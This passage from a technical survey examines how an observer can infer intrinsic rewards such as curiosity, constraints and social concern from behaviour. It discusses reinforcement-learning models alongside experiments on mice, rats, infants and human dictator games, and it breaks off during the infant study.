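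They compared the cautious method with three uses of inverse reinforcement learning: averaging the rewards from different tasks, fitting a separate reward for each task plus a shared penalty, and fitting only the penalty with the task rewards known. In grid worlds with restricted cells, only the cautious method learned to respect the limits. The third alternative failed even though the task rewards were known, so the ambiguity between θ and R cannot fully explain the failures. In a driving simulation, the cautious method learned from left and right turns and then drove safely straight ahead. The drivers trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

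A set of permitted behaviours is less informative than an intrinsic reward. Glazer and colleagues point out that a hard constraint cannot express a mild reluctance, such as preferring not to waste electricity while being willing to use it. A cap on total consumption comes closer, but it gives the agent no reason to save electricity below the cap.

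## Curiosity: a reward that depends on what the agent already knows

So far the intrinsic reward has been a fixed function θ(s,a), which gives the agent the same amount for a step in room B on its first visit and on its hundredth. A curiosity reward changes with what the agent knows. Someone who opens a parcel to find out what is inside no longer has that reason to open it once they know, even though the parcel and the act of opening it are the same as before. If the state leaves out the agent's knowledge, the same state and action can give different rewards, and the theorems about r(s,a) do not apply.

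### Why the reward changes

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, a survey by Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), uses this dependence to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. It defines an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience there. It defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about. Hunger is therefore extrinsic even though it arises inside the body, but it could still belong to θ in the additive model.

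Programmers give artificial agents several kinds of curiosity bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives formulas for the first three in the table. Learning progress is a common variant.

| Bonus | Reward for a step | What it requires besides the state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1/N, where N counts how often the agent has tried this action in this state | A record of past visits |
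| Surprise | The gap between the predicted and the actual next state | The agent's current predictions |
| Information gain | H(b) − H(b'), the fall in uncertainty | The agent's belief before and after the step |
| Learning progress | The recent fall in prediction error | The agent's past and present predictions |

Suppose the agent in the two-room example gets a reward of 1/N for its Nth step in B. Its first ten steps there earn 1, 0.5, 0.33 and so on, for a total of 2.93. An observer who assumed a fixed reward would average these and estimate 0.29 per step. That estimate is far too low for an agent entering a similar building for the first time, and far too high for this agent's hundredth step in B, which earns 0.01.

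Comparing environments can make the error worse. If the observer watches the agent with working doors on Monday and locked doors on Tuesday, some of the novelty will have worn off by Tuesday. An observer who solves the equations for both environments assumes the reward was the same on both days, and so would either find no solution or attribute the agent's loss of interest to the lock.

Some curiosity bonuses do not shrink as the agent learns. A television that changes channels at random remains unpredictable however long the agent watches, so an agent rewarded for surprise may watch it forever. Its reward for watching stays constant, so an observer using the ordinary theorems would identify it as a taste for television. An agent rewarded for information gain would lose interest once it had learned that the channels were random. Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses fall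 to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment, while bonuses for prediction error need not. A source of pure noise can therefore help an observer distinguish an agent that seeks surprise from one that seeks information.

### Putting knowledge into the state

The reward for opening a parcel changes, but the rule behind it may stay the same. An agent might always value a given reduction in uncertainty equally, in every task and environment. To express this, the observer can add the agent's belief b to the state, so that the total reward becomes

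r(s,b,a) = θ(s,b,a) + R(s,a)

The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent starts uncertain about its environment and each step changes both its surroundings and its belief. Caron and colleagues describe the belief as a probability distribution over possible dynamics. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) instead adds the complete history of states, actions and rewards to the state, which includes everything the agent could have used to form a belief. Either way, θ is a fixed function again, and the earlier theorems hold with the pair (s,b) in place of s.

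In a minimal example, room A contains a closed drawer with a coin inside. The agent does not know whether the coin shows heads or tails, and nothing else depends on which side is up. The enlarged state only has to record whether the agent has looked. A curious agent gets a reward the first time it opens the drawer and none afterwards.

Real cases need much more memory. Two rooms with visit counts from 0 to 10 make 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 states. In a maze with 127 places, recording only the agent's position and which places it has visited gives about 10⁴⁰ combinations, although the maze's layout would rule out many of them. A soft-optimal policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, and the rank test needs a column for each state in every environment.

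An agent also rarely returns to an earlier state of knowledge. An agent with a perfect memory never does, so the observer sees each enlarged state at most once in the agent's life and cannot estimate its choice probabilities there from repeated choices. The observer needs either many agents with the same curiosity and similar histories, or one agent in many fresh environments.

A shorter memory reduces both problems. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers "reward machines" from behaviour. A reward machine has a few modes, each with its own reward, and certain events switch it between modes. The drawer needs two modes, "unopened" and "opened". This works if the observer can guess that a few events matter, but a gradual loss of interest over hundreds of visits would need many modes.

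The observer also has to assume how the agent learns, because it cannot see the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent's behaviour implies that looking at the coin is worth 0.69 to it. If the agent thought heads and tails equally likely, its uncertainty was log 2 = 0.69, so it values each unit of information at 1. If it was 90 per cent sure of heads, its uncertainty was 0.33, so it values each unit at 2.1. The observer therefore cannot tell how curious the agent is from this behaviour without knowing or assuming how uncertain it was.

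Some of the enlarged state is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect it, so no number of environments can identify the reward completely. For example, the visit counts of all the rooms add up to the time elapsed, which the agent cannot change, so an agent that enjoyed each step a little less than the last would behave exactly like one that did not. The observer also cannot detect a pleasure in news that arrives regardless of the agent's actions, such as loudspeaker announcements, because curiosity affects behaviour only when the agent has some control over what it learns.

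### What an information bonus leaves visible

For information gain, we can work out how much of the motive an observer could see. The bonus for a step from belief b to belief b' is H(b) − H(b'). Adding and subtracting γH(b') gives

H(b) − H(b') = [H(b) − γH(b')] − (1 − γ)H(b')

The part in square brackets is potential shaping with the potential Φ(b) = −H(b), so it does not change the behaviour of an agent that plans optimally over its own future beliefs. Only the last term can influence that agent's behaviour. It is a penalty of (1 − γ)H(b') on every step that leaves the agent uncertain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is one per cent of the remaining uncertainty.

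It would be easy to conclude that a patient agent's curiosity is almost invisible. But an agent that never finds out pays the cost on every step, and the discounted sum is

(1 − γ)H × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = H

Finding out now instead of never is therefore worth the full H, whatever the discount factor γ. The agent loses (1 − γ)H by waiting one more step, so a more patient agent has less reason to hurry. For the coin in the drawer, the loss is 0.07 when γ is 0.9 and 0.007 when γ is 0.99.

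Suppose the agent is at the drawer and has two actions, "open" and "wait". Its temperature is 1, and its only reward is the information bonus. In one version of the experiment, the agent can open the drawer at any step. In the other, the drawer is locked permanently after the first step. The three equations for soft-optimal behaviour give the following probabilities of opening it on the first step.

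| Discount factor | Drawer stays available | Single chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 67% |

An agent without curiosity would open the drawer 50 per cent of the time in every case. While the drawer stays available, a patient agent looks nearly indifferent because it expects to open it eventually. With only one chance, the agent cannot wait, so its choice reflects the full value of the information. The gap in Q is then 0.69, which makes the odds of opening the drawer two to one.

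The observer can measure the bonus in units of task reward by attaching a penalty to the agent's single chance to open the drawer. If opening it reduces the task reward by c, the log-odds of opening are (0.69 − c)/λ, so the agent is indifferent at c = 0.69 whatever its temperature λ. Amin and colleagues search for an indifference point in the same way for fixed rewards, but here the experimenter needs a fresh drawer for each penalty, because an agent that has seen the coin gets no bonus for seeing it again.

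We can't tell from the drawer whether the reward is for information, because a one-off prize of 0.69 for pulling a handle would give every number in the table. The experimenter could test this by showing the agent the coin beforehand, which would remove an information bonus but leave the prize unchanged.

### When curiosity leaves no trace

Lidayan and colleagues apply the same algebra to a designer's problem of helping an agent explore. They extend the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues to Bayes-adaptive processes, showing that a bonus leaves the best way of exploring and learning unchanged in every such problem if and only if it has the form γΦ(h') − Φ(h), where h and h' are the histories before and after the step. They give information gain as an example, with Φ = −H and γ = 1.

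A potential-based bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged because the potentials cancel along a path. The proof of the converse gives, for any other bonus, a problem in which that bonus changes the best behaviour. The drawer with a single chance is such a problem for ordinary information gain when γ is below 1.

The property that reassures the designer also limits what the observer can learn. If the agent's bonus were H(b) − γH(b') instead of H(b) − H(b'), no experiment at that discount factor could reveal it. With γ = 0.9, this bonus is 0.69 for opening the drawer and 0.07 for every step spent not knowing. The discounted sum of the small bonuses is also 0.69, so the agent chooses 50/50 even when it has a single chance.

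Changing the discount factor would reveal this bonus, as it revealed the reward for landing in B. If the agent's discount factor fell to 0.5 and the bonus for not knowing stayed the same, the bonus would be worth only 0.14 in total, and the agent would take its single chance 64 per cent of the time.

When γ = 1, ordinary information gain has the potential-based form, but a deadline still makes it detectable in the agent's behaviour. The bonuses over the whole task add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty, so the agent is indifferent to when it learns something but prefers to finish with less uncertainty.

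In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues trained agents to play two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, with ten plays per game. The training rewarded good play over the whole game, so the agents learned how to explore as well as which machine to choose. They then added a bonus for playing whichever machine paid out first. When they used the number of such plays as a potential, the agents still learned the best strategy. When they added the bonus directly to the reward, the agents stayed too long with a poor machine that had paid out early by luck.

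Most learning programs don't plan over their own future beliefs, so a bonus that in theory has no visible effect can change their behaviour. In another experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10. A standard learning algorithm tried more levers when given a potential-based bonus for the number of different levers tried, and it still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour, which was not potential-based, kept the agent switching between the right lever and others.

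An observer could detect the potential-based bonus by watching the agents learn, but not by watching only the trained agents. The size of the effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the bonus, so the observer would also have to know how the agent learns and where it falls short of optimal planning. For a person or an animal, this is at least as hard to find out as the curiosity itself.

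### Wanting to know and needing to know

An agent with no curiosity may still explore, because what it learns can earn it more reward later. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the difference between the reward an optimal agent can expect from a state given what it has learned and the reward it could expect there with only its initial beliefs. The information from a new channel on the random television has no value in this sense, but finding that part of a maze is empty does, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

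In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21, and moving to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 10 per cent chance that the bush is the better food source. A sufficiently patient caterpillar goes to look, because it can stay if the bush is better and otherwise return to the weed permanently. An observer who left the caterpillar's beliefs out of the model would see it walk away from food and might conclude that it liked bushes or enjoyed exploring.

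Once the belief is part of the state, the value function includes the usefulness of information, and θ only has to explain exploration that future task rewards do not justify. Separating the two requires a correct model of how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent is less patient than the observer assumes, it will explore less than expected and appear to dislike information.

Changing the number of steps left gives a more direct test. Suppose one machine always pays 0.6, while another is equally likely to pay 1 every time or nothing every time, and a single try shows which. An agent that tries the unknown machine can expect 0.5 on that step. It can then choose the better machine, for an expected average of 0.8 on each later step. The table compares this with never trying the unknown machine, without discounting. The last column adds an intrinsic reward of 0.2 for finding out what the unknown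 machine pays.

| Steps left | Advantage of trying the unknown machine | With 0.2 for finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 6 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

With six steps left, both agents try the unknown machine. On the last step, only the curious agent tries it, because neither agent can use the information afterwards. The intrinsic reward is the same in each row, but the information has more practical value when there is more time left to use it.

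Robert Wilson and colleagues gave people a similar choice in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014). In their "horizon task", each game began with four instructed plays on two slot machines, either two on each or three on one and one on the other. The player then had either one or six free choices. People were more likely to begin with the machine they knew less about when they had six choices than when they had one, as expected if they wanted information to use in later choices. Choosing the less familiar machine when only one choice was left would be better evidence of curiosity, because the player could not use what they learned.

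Players also chose more randomly when they had six choices. An observer measuring curiosity with the earlier methods, which assume one temperature for all tasks, would mistake some of this extra randomness for a change in reward. Wilson's team could separate randomness from a preference for information because in some games the players knew the same amount about both machines, so that preference could not favour either.

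An experimenter can also make the information useless without shortening the task. If the known machine pays 1.2 instead of 0.6, it beats the unknown machine however the unknown machine pays. The experimenter can then offer, for a small fee, to tell the agent how the unknown machine pays without the agent having to play it. An agent that wants information only for its use will refuse at any price, while the curious agent will pay up to 0.2. Whether the information is useless depends on what the agent believes. An agent that suspects the known machine will break down tomorrow has a practical reason to learn about the other.

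Removing the task reward altogether has the same weakness. If neither machine gives a reward, an agent without curiosity has no reason to prefer one, so a preference for the unfamiliar machine would suggest curiosity. But an animal that explores an empty arena may be preparing for a time when it needs food or shelter, and the experimenter cannot easily tell it that it won't need them.

Varying the task reward so that reward and information favour different options also helps distinguish curiosity from reward-seeking. In Konaka and Naoki (2023), *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, simulated agents chose between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities. When the left option never gave a reward and the right one did half the time, an agent seeking only reward and an agent seeking only information both preferred the right, which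 gave more reward and had less predictable outcomes. This task alone therefore could not distinguish them. When the left option gave a reward half the time and the right one always did, the reward-seeker still preferred the right, but the information-seeker switched to the left.

### Learning a bonus from demonstrations

Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020), in *Show me the Way*, tried to recover an exploration bonus without fixing its form in advance. Their observer knows the task reward R(s,a) and looks for a bonus B(h,a) that may depend on the whole history h. They assume the demonstrator acts optimally for the sum of the two. This is the additive model, except that the task rewards are known and the bonus depends on histories instead of states.

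Hussenot and colleagues first train a neural network with a memory to predict the demonstrator's next action from everything that has happened so far. The network scores each action and predicts the one with the highest score. They treat these scores as Q-values, so subtracting the discounted score of the next predicted action from the score of the current one estimates the total reward. Subtracting the known task reward then leaves the bonus, which a second network learns to predict for new histories.

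The demonstrations contain only the actions the demonstrator took. The method trains the bonus for all other actions towards a low value chosen in advance, so the learned penalty for departing from the demonstrations comes partly from the method.

The team tested it in a grid with five keys and five doors, where only one key worked and it opened only one door. Opening that door gave a reward of 100, waiting gave 0, and every other action gave -1. A learner that explored too little would therefore settle for waiting. The demonstrator was a simple program that tried every key in every door, from left to right, until it found the right pair, then used that pair five times in a row. The team trained the bonus on ten demonstrations in each of 200 grids and examined it in 20 new ones.

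In the new grids, the learned bonus was higher for the demonstrator's behaviour than for random actions, standing still, or a program that did the same as the demonstrator but dropped the key on the way to the door. The team compared the learned bonus with a bonus for rarely visited states and another novelty bonus based on prediction error. Neither distinguished the demonstrator from the program that dropped the key, because the two behaviours produced about the same amount of novelty.

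The learned bonus also favoured trying the keys from left to right over trying them in reverse or random order, although the order makes no difference to what an agent learns overall. It was lower for a program that sometimes paused and for one that kept grabbing at empty squares, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as breaking a safety rule. The bonus therefore reflected style, haste and caution as well as any curiosity. This suited the team, who wanted to transfer everything that made the demonstrator effective. But B is too broad for an observer who wants to isolate curiosity, because subtracting the task reward leaves everything else that influences behaviour.

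The usual shaping ambiguity also remains, so the training procedure determines which version of the bonus is recovered. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the bonus exactly. They also had no true bonus to compare the recovered one with, because the demonstrator followed a script instead of maximising a reward.

A new learning agent given the bonus solved ten unseen grids much faster than one given a bonus for rarely visited states. An agent that explored only by occasional random actions got stuck waiting. The learned bonus therefore transferred between layouts of the same puzzle, but this does not show that it would transfer to other tasks, since a preference for carrying keys to doors from left to right would be of little use without keys or doors.

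### Mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg and colleagues gave mice seven hours to explore a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One group of ten mice was thirsty and could find water at one of the end points. A second group of ten was not thirsty, and its labyrinth had no water. Each mouse made over a hundred trips from its home port. The second group had no obvious reason to go in, so its trips are a natural place to look for curiosity.

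Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used these trips to infer rewards that change over time. They describe the reward at place s and time t as

r_t(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + … + α_K(t) u_K(s)

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every place in the labyrinth a reward, and each α is the weight of that map at a given moment. The method assumes that the mice are soft-optimal and that the weights change slowly. In simulations with 200 trips across a small grid, it recovered the two maps and the changing weights that had produced the behaviour.

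For the thirsty mice, the team analysed 200 similar trips, using 160 to fit the model and the rest to test it. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water and the other with a high reward at home. The water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

For the other group, Ashwood and colleagues used 207 trips, and again two maps predicted the remaining trips best. One was a home map, and the other gave a reward at many places throughout the maze, with an especially high one at a junction near home and a very low one at home itself. They call the second an "explore" map, because a mouse with this reward wants to leave home for the maze, and its weight was positive at the start of a trip. The place where the thirsty mice had found water was worth no more to this group than the average place, as one would expect. In both groups,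 the changing reward predicted new trips much better than a fixed one.

The "explore" map shows that these mice went into the labyrinth without water to attract them, but not that they were curious. Its reward depends on the place and the time since the trip began, not on what the mouse knows, so a corridor has the same reward on a mouse's tenth trip as on its hundredth. A mouse that disliked the home port for a while after resting there, or wanted exercise, might produce a similar map.

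A test of curiosity would compare early trips with later ones, when the labyrinth was less surprising to the mice. The analysis could not do this because it measured time only from the start of each trip. In the thirsty group, the method for selecting similar trips also excluded about the first 25 trips by each mouse, when there was most to learn. Ashwood and colleagues accepted this because they were not trying to describe learning.

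Comparing the two groups does not separate intrinsic from task reward either. If an urge to explore were part of a constant θ, it should also have influenced the thirsty mice, but no "explore" map appeared for them, and allowing a third map only produced a second version of the water map. Thirst may have hidden a weaker urge to explore, or it may have suppressed that urge, in which case the urge would not be constant. The two groups were also different animals.

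Letting the reward change over time leaves more of it undetermined, and Shehab and colleagues quantify how much. In a task with a fixed end, the one free number per state becomes one for each state at each time step. For a trip of 20 steps through the labyrinth, that gives 127 × 20 = 2,540 free numbers. Ashwood and colleagues reduce this freedom by assuming that the reward does not depend on the action, that a few maps are enough to describe it, and that the maps' weights change slowly. Their result depends on these assumptions, none of which concerns curiosity.

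### A rat with negative curiosity

Konaka and Naoki's model does include what the animal knows. A rat repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of paying out changed from time to time. The model scores each option as

expected reward + c × expected information gain

and makes the option with the higher score more likely. The weight c, which the authors call the intensity of curiosity, can change from one choice to the next and can be negative.

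Nobody can observe what a rat expects, so the model includes an assumed learning rule. In the model, the rat treats both payout probabilities as drifting at random. After each choice, it updates its estimate for the option it tried and becomes less certain about the other. A statistical procedure infers the rat's estimates, its confidence in them and its curiosity from the record of choices and rewards. In simulations, the procedure recovered the values that had generated the choices.

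For the real rat, c was negative in almost all trials, and it was −0.7 or lower in 203 of 390 choices. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the rat gave up some expected reward to avoid the less familiar option. Konaka and Naoki suggest that this makes sense for a hungry animal that wants reliable food. The estimate of c tended to rise when the rat should have been most uncertain about the payouts, especially after they had suddenly changed.

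Habit could also make a rat seem to avoid information. In this model, choosing an option makes the rat more confident about it, so the option it chose recently usually offers less information. A rat that tended to repeat its last choice would therefore often pick the less informative option, even if it were indifferent to information. To tell habit from information avoidance, an experimenter could give the rat a few forced trials on one option and then show it the results of the other without letting it choose. A rat acting from habit would still favour the option it had been choosing, while an aversion to the less familiar option should weaken.

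The model also accounts for only the next choice, so c combines any intrinsic value of information with the value of using it in later choices. A rat that expects many more trials has a practical reason to try the less familiar option, which should raise c. A rat with some interest in useful information could therefore still have a negative estimate of c if it had a stronger tendency to avoid uncertainty or repeat a choice. The horizon task separates these influences by varying the number of choices left, which this experiment did not do.

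Konaka and Naoki compared their model with two others. One fixes the weight on information at 1 and lets the weight on reward change. The weight on reward sometimes fell almost to zero when the payouts changed, and they rejected the model because a hungry rat should not suddenly stop wanting food. The other leaves out curiosity and lets the randomness of the choices vary instead. According to this model, the rat chose more randomly after the payouts changed.

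The authors concede that a good fit can't be used to choose between these models, because each has a quantity that can change from trial to trial to match almost any sequence of choices. This is the same ambiguity that arises with changing rewards, but it now involves beliefs as well. The inferred sign of the rat's curiosity therefore depends largely on assuming that its temperature stayed constant while its taste for information changed.

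## Social motives: when other agents are part of the environment

Curiosity makes the reward depend on what the agent knows. A social motive makes it depend on how somebody else is doing, and the simplest model gives the other's payoff a weight w:

total reward = own payoff + w × other's payoff

An agent with a positive w will give up some of its own reward to help the other agent, one with a negative w will do so to harm it, and one with w = 0 is indifferent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses nearly the same form. Its social agent's reward is a weight times the reward it expects the other agent to get, minus a penalty for its own action.

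Other social motives concern the relation between the two payoffs. An agent that dislikes inequality might have the reward

total reward = own payoff − α × |own payoff − other's payoff|

Economists have several versions of this idea. Andreoni, in *Preferences for Altruism*, lists models based on the absolute difference between payoffs, on their proportions, and on whether the other person has been kind. For the last kind, the state must include a record of the other person's past behaviour.

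Here, w or α stays constant across tasks, while the reward for a given act may change. For example, fetching coffee helps a colleague who wants coffee but not one who wants the post. The observer can make θ fixed again by including the other agent's wants in the state, just as the state had to include the agent's belief in the case of curiosity.

Interpreting the weight w also requires both payoffs to be on the same scale. If the observer doubles the numbers for the colleague's payoff, the inferred w halves. If the observer has the colleague's preferences reversed, w changes sign and a helper looks like a saboteur. Experiments with money avoid both problems as long as a pound is worth the same to everyone.

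### A partner is part of the dynamics

Where the agent ends up may depend on what a partner does. Let P(s'|s,a,b) be the rules, which give the chance of reaching s' when the agent takes action a and the partner takes action b, and let q(b|s) be the partner's policy. The agent then faces the dynamics

T(s'|s,a) = Σ q(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. Ullman and colleagues average over the other agents' actions in the same way. A new partner changes q and new rules change P, and either one changes T.

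In the two-room example, a colleague who always holds the door shut has the same effect on the agent as a lock. Replacing a cooperative colleague with an obstructive one can therefore show, as locking the door does, whether the agent values being in B or only the action that normally leads there, provided the agent knows which colleague it is dealing with. If the colleague reacts to the agent's earlier actions, the state must also include that history.

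If nothing the agent does affects another person's situation, that situation is exogenous, so the result on exogenous variables applies and concern for that person doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A father who has no way to contact or help his daughter behaves exactly as he would if he did not care about her. Varying his circumstances won't reveal his concern unless some of the variations let him do something for her.

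Dislike of inequality is a partial exception, because an agent that cannot change a colleague's pay can still change the gap between them by changing its own. The agent shows its dislike of inequality when it turns down a bonus that would put it ahead.

### The price of helping

A person repeatedly meets a colleague with a heavy parcel and either helps or walks past. Helping costs the person something and benefits the colleague, and nothing carries over to the next meeting. The person might also get some private pleasure from the act itself, such as the exercise. For a soft-optimal person with temperature λ, the log-odds of helping are

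(pleasure + w × benefit − cost) / λ

With a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 1, the person helps 57 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 0.3, which gives one equation with three unknowns. A person with no pleasure in the act and no concern for the colleague would help less than half the time at any temperature, so something besides the cost affects the choice, but the observer cannot tell what. The table shows four people who behave identically at this cost and benefit. The colleague is much worse off than the person in the first three columns of figures and much better off in the last.

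| What drives the person | Cost 0.3, benefit 1 | Cost 0.9, benefit 1 | Cost 0.3, benefit 3 | Cost 0.3, benefit 1, colleague better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern: w = 0.6, temperature 1 | 57% | 43% | 82% | 57% |
| Private pleasure of 0.6, temperature 1 | 57% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Concern: w = 0.9, temperature 2 | 57% | 50% | 77% | 57% |
| Dislike of inequality: α = 0.46, temperature 1 | 57% | 49% | 77% | 29% |

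Raising the cost measures the temperature λ, because the cost is a known payment. An extra cost of 0.6 lowers the first person's log-odds by 0.6, so λ is 1. But changing only the cost cannot separate concern from private pleasure, and the first two people match in the first two columns. Separating the two motives requires changing the benefit as well. Raising the benefit by 2 raises the first person's log-odds by 1.2, which gives w = 0.6 and leaves nothing for pleasure to explain. The second person's log-odds don't change with the benefit.

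No set of prices can identify the fourth person's motive while the colleague stays worse off. When the person is ahead, the inequality formula becomes (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff, which produces the same choices as a constant weight of 0.86 on the colleague's payoff with a temperature of 1.86. The two motives lead to different choices only when the colleague is ahead, because helping then widens the gap.

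### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this kind of test with money. Their 176 subjects, all economics students, played versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with an anonymous recipient who has no say. Each subject faced eight budgets, or eleven in the last session, and divided 40 to 100 tokens in each. A token was worth one to four points to the person who received it, and its value could differ between the two people. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid ten cents a point.

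The price of giving is the number of points the subject gives up for each point the recipient gets.

| Price of giving | Average share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 1 | 17–24% |
| 0.5 | 30–32% |
| 0.33 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 37% |

People gave more when giving was cheaper, much as they buy more of a good when its price falls. Eckel (2021) reviews the experiment in *Giving according to GARP* and considers this similarity its main finding.

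Before fitting any particular reward, Andreoni and Miller tested whether fixed preferences over the two payoffs could explain each subject's choices. Under GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks division X when Y was affordable should not later pick Y when X was affordable with money to spare. The same holds for longer chains of choices. Eighteen subjects broke this axiom or a stricter version of it, but only three did so by more than a small margin. The test had some power to detect inconsistent choices, since 78 per cent of simulated subjects who chose at random on the eight budgets violated the axioms, as did 95 per cent on the eleven.

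A person who always chooses optimally, with a constant weight w, gives everything when the price of giving is below w and keeps everything when it is above. Forty subjects who always kept everything fitted this exactly, as did eleven who gave everything at prices below 1 and kept everything at prices above 1. The forty were not necessarily wholly selfish, because anyone whose weight was below the lowest price they faced (a third or a quarter) would also have kept everything.

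A single price would not have been enough to identify the eleven. At a price of 1, six of them kept every token, as the selfish group did, and three split the tokens evenly. The six could be distinguished from the selfish group only when giving was cheaper, because they handed over everything when this doubled the money.

Another 25 subjects gave both people equal payoffs at every price, which no constant weight w can produce. With 40 tokens worth three points each to the subject and one to the recipient, this meant passing 30 tokens so that both got 30 points. The remaining 57 per cent of subjects fell between these patterns, and Andreoni and Miller described them with a function in which the trade-off shifts gradually as one person gets further ahead. A constant w therefore describes most people poorly, although some stable preference over payoffs describes nearly all of them.

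The last session also tested for envy. Its 34 subjects saw fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose how much each token would be worth, from zero to ten cents. Anyone who puts positive weight on the other person's payoff should choose ten. Eight subjects chose less at least once, mostly when they were behind. In the example above, choosing five cents instead of ten meant giving up 50 cents to take $6.50 away from the other person.

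A constant negative weight could explain a wish to do this, but it would make zero the best choice, and only one subject ever chose zero. The intermediate values make more sense if each additional dollar of inequality bothers a person more than the last. Even so, only four of the eight subjects made choices that any standard convex preference could explain.

Andreoni and Miller also checked whether their estimates carried over to a different game. In an earlier experiment with 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and changing partners, people had cooperated 20 per cent of the time. The estimated preferences implied a cooperation rate of between 6 and 22 per cent.

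### Reputation, favours and norms

A person can have stable preferences over payoffs without caring about the other person. Suppose the colleague with the parcel repays two-thirds of every benefit at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish person gains 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.6 for each unit of benefit they provide. Their choices would match the first row of the earlier table in every column, so varying the price cannot reveal that they are selfish.

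One-shot play does reveal the difference between the two motives. If the players will never meet again, the selfish person helps 43 per cent of the time at the original price, while the person with real concern still helps 57 per cent. Using a partner known never to return favours would work equally well. Both methods change the dynamics but not the immediate payoffs.

Experiments with repeated games fit this account but do not prove it. Andreoni and Miller compared their estimates with public goods games, in which players decide over several rounds how much to put into a shared pot. Contributions roughly matched the predictions in the first round but were lower in the last, when generosity could no longer bring later benefits. Players had also had time to learn how the game worked, which may explain part of the fall.

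A reputation for generosity can bring favours from third parties, and anonymity removes that incentive. Andreoni and Miller hid each subject's identity from the recipient, and the assistant who handed out the payments did not know what was in the envelopes. Other studies used "double-blind" games, in which even the experimenters could not find out who had given what. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) describes a version in which more than 60 per cent of dictators kept everything and none gave away half. Andreoni and Miller quote average gifts of 9 and 15 per cent from two double-blind studies, compared with 23 per cent among their own subjects at a price of 1.

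The size of this drop doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, because the studies differed in more than anonymity. Hoffman's team attributed their results to social distance, arguing that a less distant setting reminds people of what they know about norms and reciprocity. Bohnet and Frey dispute that explanation in their comment *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*. Anonymity also works only if the subjects believe in it, because those who suspect a hidden record still have a reputation to protect.

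A passive recipient removes another selfish reason to give, the fear that the recipient will reject the offer. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can veto the proposed split, which leaves both players with nothing. Proposers tend to offer nearly equal shares. *Reciprocal Motives* notes that a dislike of inequality could explain this, but a selfish fear of the veto could too. The dictator game removes the veto, and the recipient has done nothing beforehand, so the giver also has no kindness to repay.

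Even when the recipient is passive, however, someone may share because they are following a norm. Experimenters have tried changing what the situation seems to call for. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that two independent studies found dictators offered less when they could also take money from the other person. An optimal agent with fixed preferences over payoffs should not do this, because if it preferred giving two dollars to giving one or none, being able to take a dollar would not change that preference. A soft-optimal agent would sometimes take money by chance, which lowers the average offer, but it would choose between the original options in the same proportions as before. Comparing those proportions is therefore a better test of norms than comparing average offers.

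The same paper reports that dictators kept everything 97 per cent of the time when they had earned the money, the stakes were high and nobody could identify them. Many of them may still have cared about strangers. The usual dictator game has a price of 1, at which anyone with a constant weight below 1 keeps everything, as six of Andreoni and Miller's eleven efficient givers did. Someone with a weight of 0.6 would therefore make the same choice as someone with a weight of zero. Telling them apart would require repeating the anonymous experiment with a lower price of giving.

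Koch and Normann (2006) compared a double-blind game with one in which the recipients did not know that there was an experiment. They conclude that people who still give in such conditions have purely internal motives. Such motives exclude pressure from others, but they can include a norm that the giver has adopted. If that norm holds in every task, it belongs in θ as much as concern for others does.

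Varying the price of giving can sometimes distinguish a rule from a preference over payoffs. A rule such as "give a fifth" fixes the share given at every price, but the average share given by Andreoni and Miller's subjects rose from 9 to 37 per cent as giving became cheaper. Someone following a rule of equal payoffs, however, would choose exactly as the 25 equal splitters did, and no price distinguishes that rule from a taste for equality.

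### How people read each other's motives

People seem to use changes in cost in much the same way. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants short animations in which a character could go to either of two others. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. Since it reached and refused each equally often, the infants could infer its preference only from the costs. If a goal's value is its reward minus the cost of getting there, the first was worth between a low and a medium jump, and the second between a medium and a high one.

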